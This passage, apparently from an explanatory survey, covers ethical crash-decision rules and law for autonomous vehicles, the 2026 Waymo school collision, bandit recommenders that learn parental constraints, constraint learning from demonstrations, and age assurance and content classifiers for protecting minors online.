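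The researchers generated 10,000 scenarios with gaps of 5 to 10 metres and speeds of 65 to 79 kilometres an hour. They trained the middle vehicle's software with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and SAC.

| How the middle vehicle brakes | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| At the best constant rate | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Learned braking with a backstop (SAC) | 59.0% | 5.7 |
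| Learned braking with a backstop (PPO) | 59.7% | 5.6 |

The middle vehicle has the best brakes and starts braking before the third, so if it brakes as hard as it can, the third runs into it at speed. Braking more gently at a constant rate removes most of the harm. The learned policies reduce the harm further because they can vary the braking. In one test, the PPO policy briefly accelerated before braking fully, which kept the middle vehicle further from the third.

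The backstop uses either the learned policy or the best constant rate, whichever has the lower predicted harm. To show why this helps, Wang and colleagues tested a policy whose training they had stopped early. Without the backstop, this policy had collisions in 75% of scenarios, compared with 85% for the constant rate, but its average harm was higher, at 12.2 against 9.9. With the backstop, it had collisions in 60% of scenarios and its average harm was 7.4.

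The results show only total harm, so they don't show whether the improvement meant more harm to the middle vehicle's occupants. The scenario also had no pedestrian in front, whom gentler braking would have endangered. Most of the danger came from the vehicles driving so close together. With the settings used earlier for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, two vehicles at 72 kilometres an hour would need a gap of about 40 metres.

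### Choosing who bears the harm

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, work through a case in which braking is not enough. A car with three people inside is travelling at 54 kilometres an hour. It can swerve left into an oncoming car with two people inside, go straight on and hit a child, or swerve right into a wall. The researchers multiply each party's change of speed by a factor for vulnerability, and allow for a small chance that the car ends up on a neighbouring path. This gives the following expected harms:

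| Option | Own car | Oncoming car | Child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into the oncoming car | 7.0 | 15.1 | 1.6 | 23.7 |
| Straight, into the child | 2.5 | 1.7 | 12.6 | 16.7 |
| Right, into the wall | 12.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 14.2 |

The figures for the car's own occupants are based on a swerve succeeding 80% of the time, although the text gives 90%. Correcting this changes none of the choices below.

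Under a rule that minimises total harm, the car hits the wall. The rule counts everyone equally, and over many crashes it should leave fewer people hurt. But the sum above counts each car once, however many people are in it. Counting the three occupants and the two people in the oncoming car separately gives a score of 39.5 for hitting the wall and 23.3 for hitting the child, so under the same rule the car would hit the child.

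Minimising harm can also punish people for being careful. Evans and colleagues recall an example from Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, in which a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises harm would hit the rider with the helmet, who would probably suffer less, and this gives motorcyclists a reason not to wear helmets. Choosing to hit the other rider would look like a punishment for not wearing one.

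Protecting the occupants first means hitting the child, because that is safest for the people in the car. The argument for this rule is that passengers have trusted the car with their lives and can't take over. Evans and colleagues think that passengers may see the car as acting on their behalf, and that some partiality towards them could be morally admirable. The argument against it is that the occupants have seat belts and airbags and chose to make the trip, while the child has no such protection and never agreed to the risk.

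A rule that protects whoever is not at fault is appealing because careful people don't suffer for the mistakes of careless ones, and everyone has a reason to follow traffic law. If the child ran out illegally, a car following the rule hits her to spare the people in both cars, a penalty far out of proportion to the offence. If she was crossing legally, neither she nor the passengers nor the people in the oncoming car did anything wrong, so the rule doesn't determine whom to protect. Fault is also hard to establish in a fraction of a second, since courts can take months to do it.

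Evans and colleagues propose Ethical Valence Theory, in which the car weighs the claims of the people it could harm. Every road user has a claim not to be harmed, and the worse the injury would be, the stronger the claim. Each person also has a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public finds it to protect that kind of person. In their example, which draws on surveys of public preferences, child pedestrians rank highest and adult passengers lowest. A "moral profile" then determines how the car balances its passengers' claims against other people's.

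They test two profiles. "Risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest rank unless the car's passengers face severe injury. "Threshold egoism" protects the passengers unless someone of higher rank faces severe injury. Injury counts as severe for a pedestrian when the impact is above 25 kilometres an hour, and for someone in a car that hits something head-on when the change of speed is above 28 kilometres an hour.

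| Decision rule | At 54 km/h | At 27 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | Child | Child |
| Least total harm, counting each car once | Wall | Wall |
| Least total harm, counting each person | Child | Child |
| Protect occupants | Child | Child |
| Risk-averse altruism | Child | Wall |
| Threshold egoism | Wall | Child |

At the higher speed, the "altruistic" car hits the child because hitting the wall would severely injure its passengers, and the "egoistic" car hits the wall because hitting the child would severely injure her. Both choices reverse at the lower speed. The profile names are therefore a poor guide to what the car will do, and a small change of speed near a threshold can change who gets hurt.

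The lower-speed case also shows a weakness in the measure of harm. Hitting the child at 20 kilometres an hour scores 5.6, while hitting the wall at 22 scores 6.1 for the passengers, so the crash counts as worse for people in a car than for a child on foot. At these speeds the vulnerability factor barely changes the score. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of vulnerability is imperfect, and they offer the profiles as illustrations, not recommendations. Their theory adds a way to state the choices openly, so that a regulator could examine them before a crash.

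### What the law requires

Some of these options are illegal in Europe. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the federal transport minister, wrote an influential code of 20 rules. In iMOVE Australia's summary, protecting people comes before protecting property, and in an unavoidable accident nobody may distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The code also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who are not. The commission thought that a true choice between one life and another depends too much on the circumstances to standardise in advance.

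The distinction between offsetting victims and reducing injuries is hard to apply in software. A planner that minimises expected injuries over millions of trips reduces injuries in general, but in a particular crash it may steer towards one person to spare two.

Germany put part of the code into its road traffic law in 2021. The law requires an autonomous car to have an accident-avoidance system that prevents and reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, the system may not weigh lives by personal characteristics. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes that the law does not explicitly rule out choosing by the number of people at risk.

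EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, also bans weighing lives by personal characteristics. It forbids giving the protection of people outside the vehicle lower priority than the protection of those inside. This rules out always putting occupants first, and probably threshold egoism too. The ban on personal characteristics rules out the age ranks in the valence example, though Evans and colleagues suggest that ranks based only on the type of road user, such as cyclist or pedestrian, might be acceptable.

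The draft UN regulation on automated driving that a working party agreed in January 2026 uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark. This benchmark covers how a car approaches danger as well as what it does at the last moment. Manufacturers would have to support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

None of these rules settles what a car should do when it must hit one of two strangers, one on each path, who differ only in where they are standing. France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (2022) discussed unavoidable accidents but made no specific recommendation. Without a rule for this case, the choice may depend on whatever else is in the planner's score, such as which path is slightly smoother.

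### The dispute over trolley problems

Philosophers call such choices trolley problems, after Philippa Foot's 1967 example of a runaway tram whose driver can steer away from five people and towards one. Censi and colleagues wrote that these problems are not idle speculation for self-driving cars. Others doubt that engineers can learn much from them.

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, identify three differences between trolley problems and decisions about how self-driving cars should handle accidents. In a trolley problem, one person decides on the spot and considers only a few facts, whereas many people decide in advance how a car will behave and can consider anything relevant. Trolley problems also set aside moral and legal responsibility, which matters a great deal after a real crash. Finally, the tram driver knows exactly what will happen,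 while a car's planner has only probabilities. Goodall argued in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016) that the ethics of driving is better understood as risk management, which is close to what Geisslinger's planner does on every trip.

In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) prefers to study ordinary situations, such as how a car should approach a crossing when it can't see clearly. A dilemma arises only in the unusual case where the car has enough control to choose whom it hits but not enough to avoid hitting anyone. De Freitas and colleagues (2020) add in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that a car could rarely detect such a situation reliably or carry out its choice. One of those colleagues, Censi, led the work on rulebooks, and his own experiment illustrates the difficulty. The researchers had to limit the Zoe's braking to 3.5 metres per second squared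 to make the collision unavoidable. At 8 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped in less than 6 metres.

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2020) argues that trolley problems don't have to be realistic to be useful, because they isolate one moral consideration at a time, much as a laboratory experiment isolates one cause. If people still think fault matters when everything else is equal, that is a reason to give it some weight in ordinary planning, as Geisslinger's responsibility term does.

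The objection that such dilemmas are rare is also weaker for a fleet than for one driver. A fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet a once-in-100-million-mile situation about once a year. But the critics are right that a planner's knowledge is limited. In the valence example, the choice between hitting a child and hitting a wall depends on a few kilometres an hour and on a harm formula that its designers call imperfect. A rule for such cases should therefore be simple and should still work when the estimates are wrong. Braking in lane, and swerving only into clearly empty space, does this better than the alternatives. It also leaves developers more time to work on the speed control and hazard detection that prevent dilemmas.

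### The collision in Santa Monica

The collision in which a Waymo hit a child in January 2026 was close to physically unavoidable. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school at about 8:30 in the morning. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane of the next street. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 miles an hour, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

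Police said the student in the Waymo collision had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from a crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. A rule that protected only people who were not at fault would have given her less protection. But the car had no occupants and the NTSB account mentions nobody else in its path, so protecting her put no one else at risk, and braking was the sensible action under any of the rival rules.

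Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car was travelling below 6 miles an hour at contact. Waymo's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. At those speeds, the car had about 12% of its original kinetic energy left at impact, and a human-driven car would have had 68%. If the model is right, quick braking made a large difference.

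Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison starts too late. Waymo modelled how a driver would react once the child was visible, but Koopman says a careful driver would already have slowed down because children often appear from behind vehicles at school drop-off. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that such a driver might also have taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wants Waymo to release its video, which would show what the child was doing before she emerged.

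Waymo's own figures support Koopman's point. Braking from 17 miles an hour to 6 removes as much energy as braking from about 16 to a standstill. With the same braking over the same distance, a car travelling at 15 would have stopped before reaching the girl, so the extra two miles an hour may have mattered more than any decision the planner made after detecting her. The speed limit at the collision site was 25, but the car had left a 15-mile-an-hour zone only about 12 metres earlier. This calculation is rough because the speeds are rounded, and a slower car would have arrived slightly later, when the girl was somewhere else.

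By September 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA's inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), also covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, and what this car did after the impact. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed it to the kerb.

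What a car does after a collision can matter as much as the collision. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*). Pulling over is usually safe after a crash, but here the car needed to stay where it was.

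## Learning from a parent's examples what not to recommend

Parents can often judge a particular film more easily than they can write a rule that covers every film. In *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (2018), Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues therefore built a recommender that learns its constraint from examples. Their method, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, first learns from a teacher which recommendations are allowed. It then learns from ratings which recommendations people enjoy, and combines the two.

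### How a bandit learns

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options whose rewards are unknown at the start. The name comes from "one-armed bandit" slot machines, which is also why researchers call the options arms. The software receives the reward of only the arm it picks, so it has to divide its choices between arms that have done well and arms it has rarely tried. In a contextual bandit, the software is also given some facts before each choice, called the context, such as a film's genres.

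Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the expected reward of arm k is a weighted sum of these facts:

E[r_k] = μ_k · c

Here c is the context and μ_k holds the weights for arm k, which the software has to learn. Thompson sampling keeps a bell curve of plausible weights for each arm. At each step, it draws one set of weights from each curve and picks the arm whose draw gives the highest score. It then uses the reward to narrow that arm's curve. An arm it has rarely tried has a wide curve, which sometimes produces a draw high enough for the arm to be tried again.

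### Teaching, then recommending

In the teaching phase, the software makes N trial choices, and a teacher marks each one as allowed (1) or forbidden (0). From these marks it learns a second set of weights, which predict permission. In the recommending phase, it sees ratings but gets no feedback on violations, because a parent can't check every recommendation. It picks the arm with the highest value of:

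σ × predicted reward + (1 − σ) × predicted permission

The designer sets σ between 0 and 1. At 0 the software follows only what the teacher taught it, and at 1 it follows only the ratings.

Suppose a slasher film has a predicted reward of 0.9 and a predicted permission of 0.1, while an animated adventure has 0.6 and 0.9. At σ = 0.5, the adventure scores higher, 0.75 to 0.5. At σ = 0.8, the slasher film scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. The blend treats the parent's refusal as a weighted penalty, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

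Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1. If the software predicted permission perfectly, any σ below 0.5 would filter out every forbidden option whenever an allowed one existed, because no gain in reward could make up for the lost permission. But its predictions are imperfect, and it also draws the permission weights at random. The permission curves stay as wide as they were when the teaching ended, while ratings keep narrowing the reward curves.

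### What the regret theorem means

Regret is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward the software earned. Balakrishnan and colleagues give an upper bound on the total regret after T recommendations, which in simplified form is:

R(T) ≤ σ × L(T) + (1 − σ) × c_max × T × D

L(T) is a known bound for ordinary Thompson sampling, c_max is the size of the largest context, and D is the distance between the reward weights and the permission weights.

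The first part is the loss from having to learn people's tastes, and it grows roughly as T^((1+z)/2), where z is a constant between 0 and 1. If z is 0.5, making 16 times as many recommendations raises this part only about eightfold, so the average loss per recommendation halves. The second part is the loss from following the parent's rules, and it grows in proportion to T. If it is 0.02 points per recommendation, it totals 1,000 points after 50,000 recommendations and 2,000 after 100,000. More learning can't remove this loss, because the child keeps wanting films that the parent forbids. If parent and child want the same things, D is zero and so is the second part.

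The theorem works better as an explanation than as a guarantee. As printed, it adds the two sets of weights, which would leave the second part large even when the weights agree. The proof instead starts from their difference, as the paper's interpretation requires. It also measures regret using the blended score of the chosen arm rather than the reward that arm actually earns.

A second theorem compares the software with the best possible blend of reward and permission, and total regret then grows more slowly than T. The rules still reduce reward by as much as before, but regret no longer includes that loss because the policy used for comparison obeys rules too. Neither theorem limits the number of violations.

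### The film experiment

The researchers tested the method on MovieLens, a public collection of 20 million film ratings. They took the 100 users who had rated the most films and the 1,000 films with the most ratings, and filled in missing ratings with estimates based on similar users. MovieLens had no parental rules, so they invented some. They assigned each user an age band at random, in proportions based on US census figures. They then made a table of which genres each band could see, and forbade any film that had at least one forbidden genre.

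The software learned these rules from examples drawn from 200 films, then made 50,000 recommendations using other films. For comparison, another agent used the true rules as a filter. The table shows averages over five runs with 100,000 randomly chosen teaching examples.

| Agent | Violations | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| True rules as a filter | 0 | 0.229 |
| σ = 0 | 0 | 0.277 |
| σ = 0.25 | 0 | 0.222 |
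| σ = 0.5 | 212 | 0.193 |
| σ = 0.75 | 2,417 | 0.181 |
| σ = 1 | 27,654 | about 0.18 |

With σ at 1, the software broke the rules in 55% of its recommendations. At 0.5 it broke them in 0.4%, and at 0.25 it learned to obey them without being given the rules. Raising σ from 0.75 to 1 multiplied the violations by eleven but barely changed the regret.

The choice of teaching examples mattered as much as their number. The researchers also let Thompson sampling pick the examples, and expected this to work better than choosing at random. It worked worse. At σ = 0.25, the numbers of violations were:

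| Teaching examples | Chosen at random | Chosen by Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 258 | 572 |
| 10,000 | 31 | 232 |
| 50,000 | 7 | 349 |
| 75,000 | 6 | 180 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 542 |

This is probably because Thompson sampling, even while it is learning, keeps proposing items it already predicts the teacher will allow. It therefore sees too few refusals to learn where the boundary lies. A parent who judged only the films a child had already chosen might likewise give the child too few examples of what is not allowed.

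No parent would supply 100,000 examples. At ten seconds each, they would take about 280 hours, and even 5,000 would take 14.

### Did the rules cost little?

Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that their software can obey the constraints without significantly reducing its reward. With σ at 0.25, it lost about 0.04 points more per recommendation than the agent that followed only ratings, or about a fifth of a star if the reward scale corresponds to five stars.

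In one of the five tests with random teaching, the blend at 0.25 also did slightly better than the agent with the true rules, but this may be chance. The blend had higher regret than that agent in the other four tests. The agent's own regret varied between 0.215 and 0.229 across the five tests, even though it used no teaching examples.

The agent with the true rules is also a weak standard for comparison. At σ = 0.5, the blend earned about 1,800 more points than that agent over 50,000 recommendations. No recommendation earns more than one point, so the blend's 212 violations can account for at most 212 of the extra points. The rest must have come from better choices among the allowed options, so the agent with the true rules fell well short of the best reward possible under those rules.

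A bigger problem is that the arms in this experiment were users and the contexts were films, so the software received a film and chose whom to recommend it to. If the rules forbade recommending a horror film to a 14-year-old, the software could offer it to an adult who liked horror. A real recommender has to find something else for the same child, and the experiment doesn't measure how much the child loses.

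Assigning ages at random also removed any link between age and taste. If real teenagers are especially keen on the films their parents forbid, the rules will reduce the recommender's performance more than they did here. The rules were unusually easy to learn because they depended only on age and genre, and the software had every film's genres. Genre labels can't capture a parent's objection to one scene in a thriller. The youngest age band was 12 to 17, so the experiment included no younger children.

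The count treats all violations as equal. Showing a 17-year-old a mildly unsuitable romance adds one to the total, and so does showing a 12-year-old a brutal horror film. A designer could partly fix this by replacing the blend with a cap on each choice, stricter for worse content, so that high ratings could never outweigh a predicted refusal.

### When every gain breaks a rule

The second experiment used patient records for warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and is hard to dose correctly. The software saw 39 facts about each patient, chose a low, medium or high dose, and received a reward if the choice was correct. The researchers then added two invented characteristics to the records at random. The drug would seriously reduce the quality of life of a patient with both, so the software should choose a fourth option, no dose.

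Here the reward and the constraint conflict directly, because the software can earn a reward from a protected patient only by breaking the rule. If a quarter of patients were protected, software that obeyed the rule would lose an average of a quarter of a point per patient for as long as it ran, which is the steady loss in the first theorem.

After 50,000 teaching examples, the blend at σ = 0.25 had about the same regret as the agent with the true rule, but made about 1,500 mistakes in 20,000 trials. Those mistakes affected 7.5% of all patients and a larger share of protected patients, which would be 30% if a quarter of patients were protected. The paper reports nearly 20,000 mistakes for the other agents, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that covers only patients who have both characteristics. Even setting that figure aside, the result is much weaker than the one for films, and the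 possible harm is worse.

### Measuring the distance between two rankings

A parent's priorities can also be written as a CP-net, the kind of conditional ranking that Rossi and Mattei describe. The software then needs a measure of how far the child's preferences are from the parent's. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) compares approximate measures with the standard Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders.

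Suppose a child ranks four films as slasher, adventure, documentary, cartoon, and the parent ranks them as adventure, cartoon, documentary, slasher. They disagree on four of the six pairs. Counting pairs soon becomes slow, so the researchers use approximations. Ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 possible films, which form more than 500,000 pairs.

Parents can read and correct a CP-net, and they don't have to label thousands of films. But the distance between two whole rankings can be small even when parent and child seriously disagree about one film. If they rank 100 films and agree on the order of 99, but the child puts the slasher film first and the parent puts it last, they disagree on only 99 of 4,950 pairs, or 2%. Software that follows the child's preferences whenever the distance is small would recommend the slasher film. *Preferences and ethical principles in decision making* reports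 that conforming to the ethical ranking does not significantly reduce the quality of decisions for the user, but an average result is little evidence of how the software would treat the film a parent most wants to avoid.

### Switching between two policies

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) keeps the two learned policies separate. It uses the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a capsule makes the ghosts edible for a short time, and eating one then earns 200 points. The researchers forbade eating ghosts, but taught this rule only through 100 demonstrations.

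The demonstrations came from software that the researchers had trained to avoid ghosts, with a 3% chance of a random move at each step to imitate human error. A second program used these games to infer what reward the player seemed to be maximising, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It correctly gave eating a ghost a large negative value. Its task was fairly easy because the researchers had told it to consider only dots eaten, ghosts eaten, winning and losing.

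A policy trained on the inferred values ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1,269 points, where the maximum without eating ghosts is 1,370. A policy trained only on points averaged 1,676. At each step, a bandit, which the researchers call an orchestrator, chose which of the two policies would make the next move. A weight λ set the balance between them, from 0 (points only) to 1 (constraint only).

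At moderate weights, the orchestrator used the points policy until the ghosts became edible, switched to the constrained policy until the danger had passed, and switched back. Designers can see which policy made each move, which a blended score doesn't show. A recommender built this way could at least show a parent whether a video came from the policy learned from the parent's examples.

Like σ, though, λ is a weight with no obvious link to the number of violations. Below 0.215 the player ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. A designer who adjusted λ slightly to raise the score could cross from one range to the other without warning. The neat switching also depended on the researchers' choice of context, since the orchestrator was given only the distance to the nearest edible ghost. A recommender would have to work out when a child was close to something unsuitable.

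### Learning from safe examples alone

More recent research tries to infer a constraint without examples of anyone breaking it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a method that alternates between two steps. The software trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current estimate of the constraint. It then revises the estimate to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's as sharply as possible. If the policy keeps taking a high-reward shortcut that the expert never takes, the shortcut is probably forbidden.

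Many such methods must either try out forbidden behaviour during training or learn from recordings of it. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that does neither. From safe demonstrations, the method learns a model of how a robot moves. It uses the model to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour as a likely violation. In simulated robot tasks, it was safer than earlier methods that learn from recorded data, and it needed less data.

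This matters more for cars than for films, because a parent can refuse a horror film during set-up without anyone watching it, whereas it is dangerous to make a car pass too close to a cyclist on a real road just to produce an example. The method also assumes that the expert pursues a known reward nearly as well as the constraint allows. A good driver may come close to that, but a parent may never pick a certain cartoon simply because they haven't heard of it.

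A system that learns from safe examples may still behave unsafely. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, explicitly trade caution against high-reward behaviour that may include unsafe steps, so the designer again has to decide how much risk a higher reward justifies.

Another way to improve on random examples is to choose the most informative ones. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) does this for robots, because existing methods can need a large number of demonstrations. A recommender could likewise have a parent review the films for which its predictions are least certain, instead of those it predicts the parent would approve.

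### Examples or descriptions?

A language model has already learned a good deal about what makes a film violent or frightening, so it may need only a description or a few examples. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to teach software which YouTube comments to remove. The 37 participants, none of whom could program, had 15 minutes each to label examples, write keyword rules and write instructions for a language model.

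The written instructions had the highest recall, meaning they removed the largest share of the unwanted comments, about 21 percentage points more than labelling and 23 points more than rules. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, and most of the improvement came within the first few minutes. Participants found labelling the least demanding method, particularly when they knew what they disliked but couldn't put it into words, but it gave them few ways to correct a mistake. One participant worried that if the unwanted comments all happened to mention Texas, the software would learn to remove comments about Texas.

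The participants were mostly students filtering comments for themselves, and the language model was from 2023, so the exact differences may not hold for parents and current models. The Texas problem would still affect a parent who rejected five violent films that all happened to be set in space.

*YouthCare* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines examples with a description that parents can check. A parent or child marks videos as suitable or unsuitable, and a language model turns these choices into a list of keywords, weighted from −2 to 2, that either of them can edit. Ten parent-child pairs, with children aged 8 to 15, tried the system for up to an hour. Most noticed that it sometimes missed keywords when it learned only from their videos, and found it more accurate once they had also edited the list. These are impressions from a short trial, and the study did not count how many unsuitable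 videos got through over weeks of use.

With an editable list, a parent could have deleted "space" and kept "violence", which is hard to do with a bandit's weights. But a list doesn't ensure that the software will detect violence in the next video.

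## Withholding unsuitable content from minors

A parent's keyword list protects one child, and only if the parent sets it up. A platform also has to protect children whose parents never open the settings, and it often doesn't know which of its users are children. To withhold an unsuitable video from a child, it must recognise both that the user is a child and that the video is unsuitable. If it recognises 80% of its child users and detects 80% of unsuitable videos, and the two kinds of error are independent, it stops only 64% of the unsuitable videos that would otherwise have reached children.

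### Is the viewer a child?

The cheapest method is to ask for a date of birth. This collects almost no personal data, but a child can get past it with one false answer. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, lists such self-declaration among the methods that cannot be highly effective. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required stronger checks on services that allow pornography and some other material harmful to children. Ofcom counted 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, up from 3 million in the first half. Of these services, 91% offered to estimate a user's age from their face and 84% offered to match a photo ID.

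Estimating age from a face requires only a selfie, but the result is approximate. Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline* gives average errors of 1.1 years for people aged 13 to 17 and 2.1 years for those aged 18 to 24, as measured by Yoti, which sells the technology. ABC News reported in June 2025 that, in preliminary results from an Australian government trial, 85% of estimates were within 18 months of the true age.

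An error of a year hardly matters for a nine-year-old, but it often decides the outcome for someone close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 16, and errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with Yoti's average error of 1.1 years. The software then makes these mistakes about people who have just turned 15 or 17:

| Estimated age needed to pass | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who fail |
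|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23% | 23% |
| 17 | 7% | 50% |
| 18 | 1.5% | 77% |

Ofcom calls a pass mark above the legal age limit a challenge age. It keeps out most children who are slightly too young, and older teenagers who fail can prove their age another way. Yoti reports that its software estimates 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds to be under 21, so an adults-only service with a challenge age of 21 would let through 0.7% of them. Ofcom examined five social media services that put particular content behind an age check, and four used face estimation without a challenge age.

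Matching a passport to a live photo is more precise, but not everyone has a passport. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reports that Ofcom shortlisted four ways of checking whether someone is 16: photo ID, bank records, digital identity services and face estimation, preferably backed by a second method. Ofcom judged parental consent ineffective. It estimates that 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID and 90% have a bank account. About 100,000 of the UK's roughly 1.6 million people of that age therefore have no photo ID.

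On the services Ofcom studied, photo ID checks classified 73% of users as adults, compared with 58% for face estimation. These figures don't show which method makes more mistakes, because different people choose different checks. A teenager without ID, for example, is more likely to try face estimation.

Some platforms infer age from a user's activity and account details instead of asking. For four such services, Ofcom compared the number of users given child protections with its own estimate of how many children used the service. In some cases the services' numbers were consistently lower, which suggests that they had missed many children. Part of the gap may exist because Ofcom's estimates include people who were not logged in. Inference also takes time, since a child has to use the service before the software has any behaviour to analyse. Ofcom therefore expects services to protect everyone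 they have not yet determined to be an adult, including people who gave an adult's date of birth.

Children can also evade age checks that work. *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, from PocketGamer.biz, reports that 5% of children in Ofcom's research said they had bypassed one, though others may not have admitted it. A quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a virtual private network (VPN) in the previous six months. A VPN can make a British user appear to be in a country without age checks, but people also use VPNs for other reasons.

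### When a family shares an account

All these methods rely on each account having only one user. On a family tablet, a 45-year-old may pass the check and a ten-year-old may then watch on the same account. Repeating the check would help, but Ofcom's data suggest that many services keep the first result.

Suppose a child accounts for 20% of the viewing sessions on such an account. Adult settings would leave the child unprotected, while child settings would restrict the 80% of sessions in which an adult is watching. A platform could instead try to infer who is watching. If 60% of the child's sessions and 5% of the adults' sessions begin with a cartoon, a session that begins with a cartoon has a 75% chance of being the child's.

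But if 2% of the child's sessions and 10% of the adults' begin with a horror film, the software will estimate a 95% probability that anyone who starts one is an adult. It will therefore give the child the highest probability of being an adult when the child most needs protection. Its average accuracy would hide this, because the child rarely picks a horror film and the software is usually right.

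Separate profiles work better, provided that the adult profile needs a PIN, because otherwise a child can switch to it in a second. A family that doesn't want to manage profiles could choose a shared setting suitable for its youngest member and enter a PIN for anything else. This takes the adults some effort, but the system doesn't have to guess who is holding the tablet.

### Is the video unsuitable?

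The Online Safety Act divides harmful content into three groups. The most serious covers pornography and content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The second includes bullying, abuse based on characteristics such as race or disability, incitement to violence, and dangerous challenges. The third is open-ended and can include material that is harmful only when seen repeatedly.

A recommender can use film ratings from people who have watched the whole work, but these ratings depend on local standards. *The King's Speech* received an R rating in the United States, where under-17s then needed an adult with them, but a 12A in British cinemas, mainly because the two boards treat swearing differently. Ratings also describe complete films, so they are of little use for judging a 30-second clip, and no board could rate every video that users upload. Platforms can ask uploaders to label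 their own videos, but uploaders who want a large audience have a reason not to do so.

Platforms therefore rely on classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to estimate whether an item is unsuitable. Suppose 2% of a platform's million videos are unsuitable for children. A strict classifier catches 95% of the unsuitable videos but wrongly flags 5% of the suitable ones. A lenient classifier catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

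| | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable videos withheld | 19,000 | 16,000 |
| Unsuitable videos missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Suitable videos withheld | 49,000 | 4,900 |
| Share of withheld videos that are unsuitable | 28% | 77% |

Most of the videos the strict classifier withholds are harmless, even though it correctly classifies about 95% of suitable videos and about 95% of unsuitable ones. Suitable videos outnumber unsuitable ones 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many false positives (harmless videos treated as harmful). The share of withheld videos that are unsuitable depends on how common unsuitable videos are in the material. If 20% of videos were unsuitable, as might happen in a search about extreme dieting, 83% of what the same classifier withheld would be unsuitable. If only 0.1% were unsuitable, the figure would be 2%.

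The strict classifier stops 3,000 more unsuitable videos but also withholds 44,100 more suitable ones, nearly 15 for each extra unsuitable video it stops. It is the better choice only if showing a child an unsuitable video is at least about 15 times as bad as hiding a suitable one. That seems true for instructions on self-harm but not for mild swearing, so a single classifier setting will be too strict for some material and too lenient for the rest.

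Human reviewers can improve the result. If they check all 68,000 videos that the strict classifier flags, and correctly judge 90% of the unsuitable videos and 90% of the suitable ones, the platform withholds 17,100 unsuitable videos and 4,900 suitable ones. That is 1,100 more unsuitable videos than the lenient classifier stops, with no more false positives. At 30 seconds per video, the review takes about 570 hours. The improvement is smaller if reviewers tend to misjudge the same videos as the classifier, which may happen especially when understanding a joke or slang term requires local knowledge.

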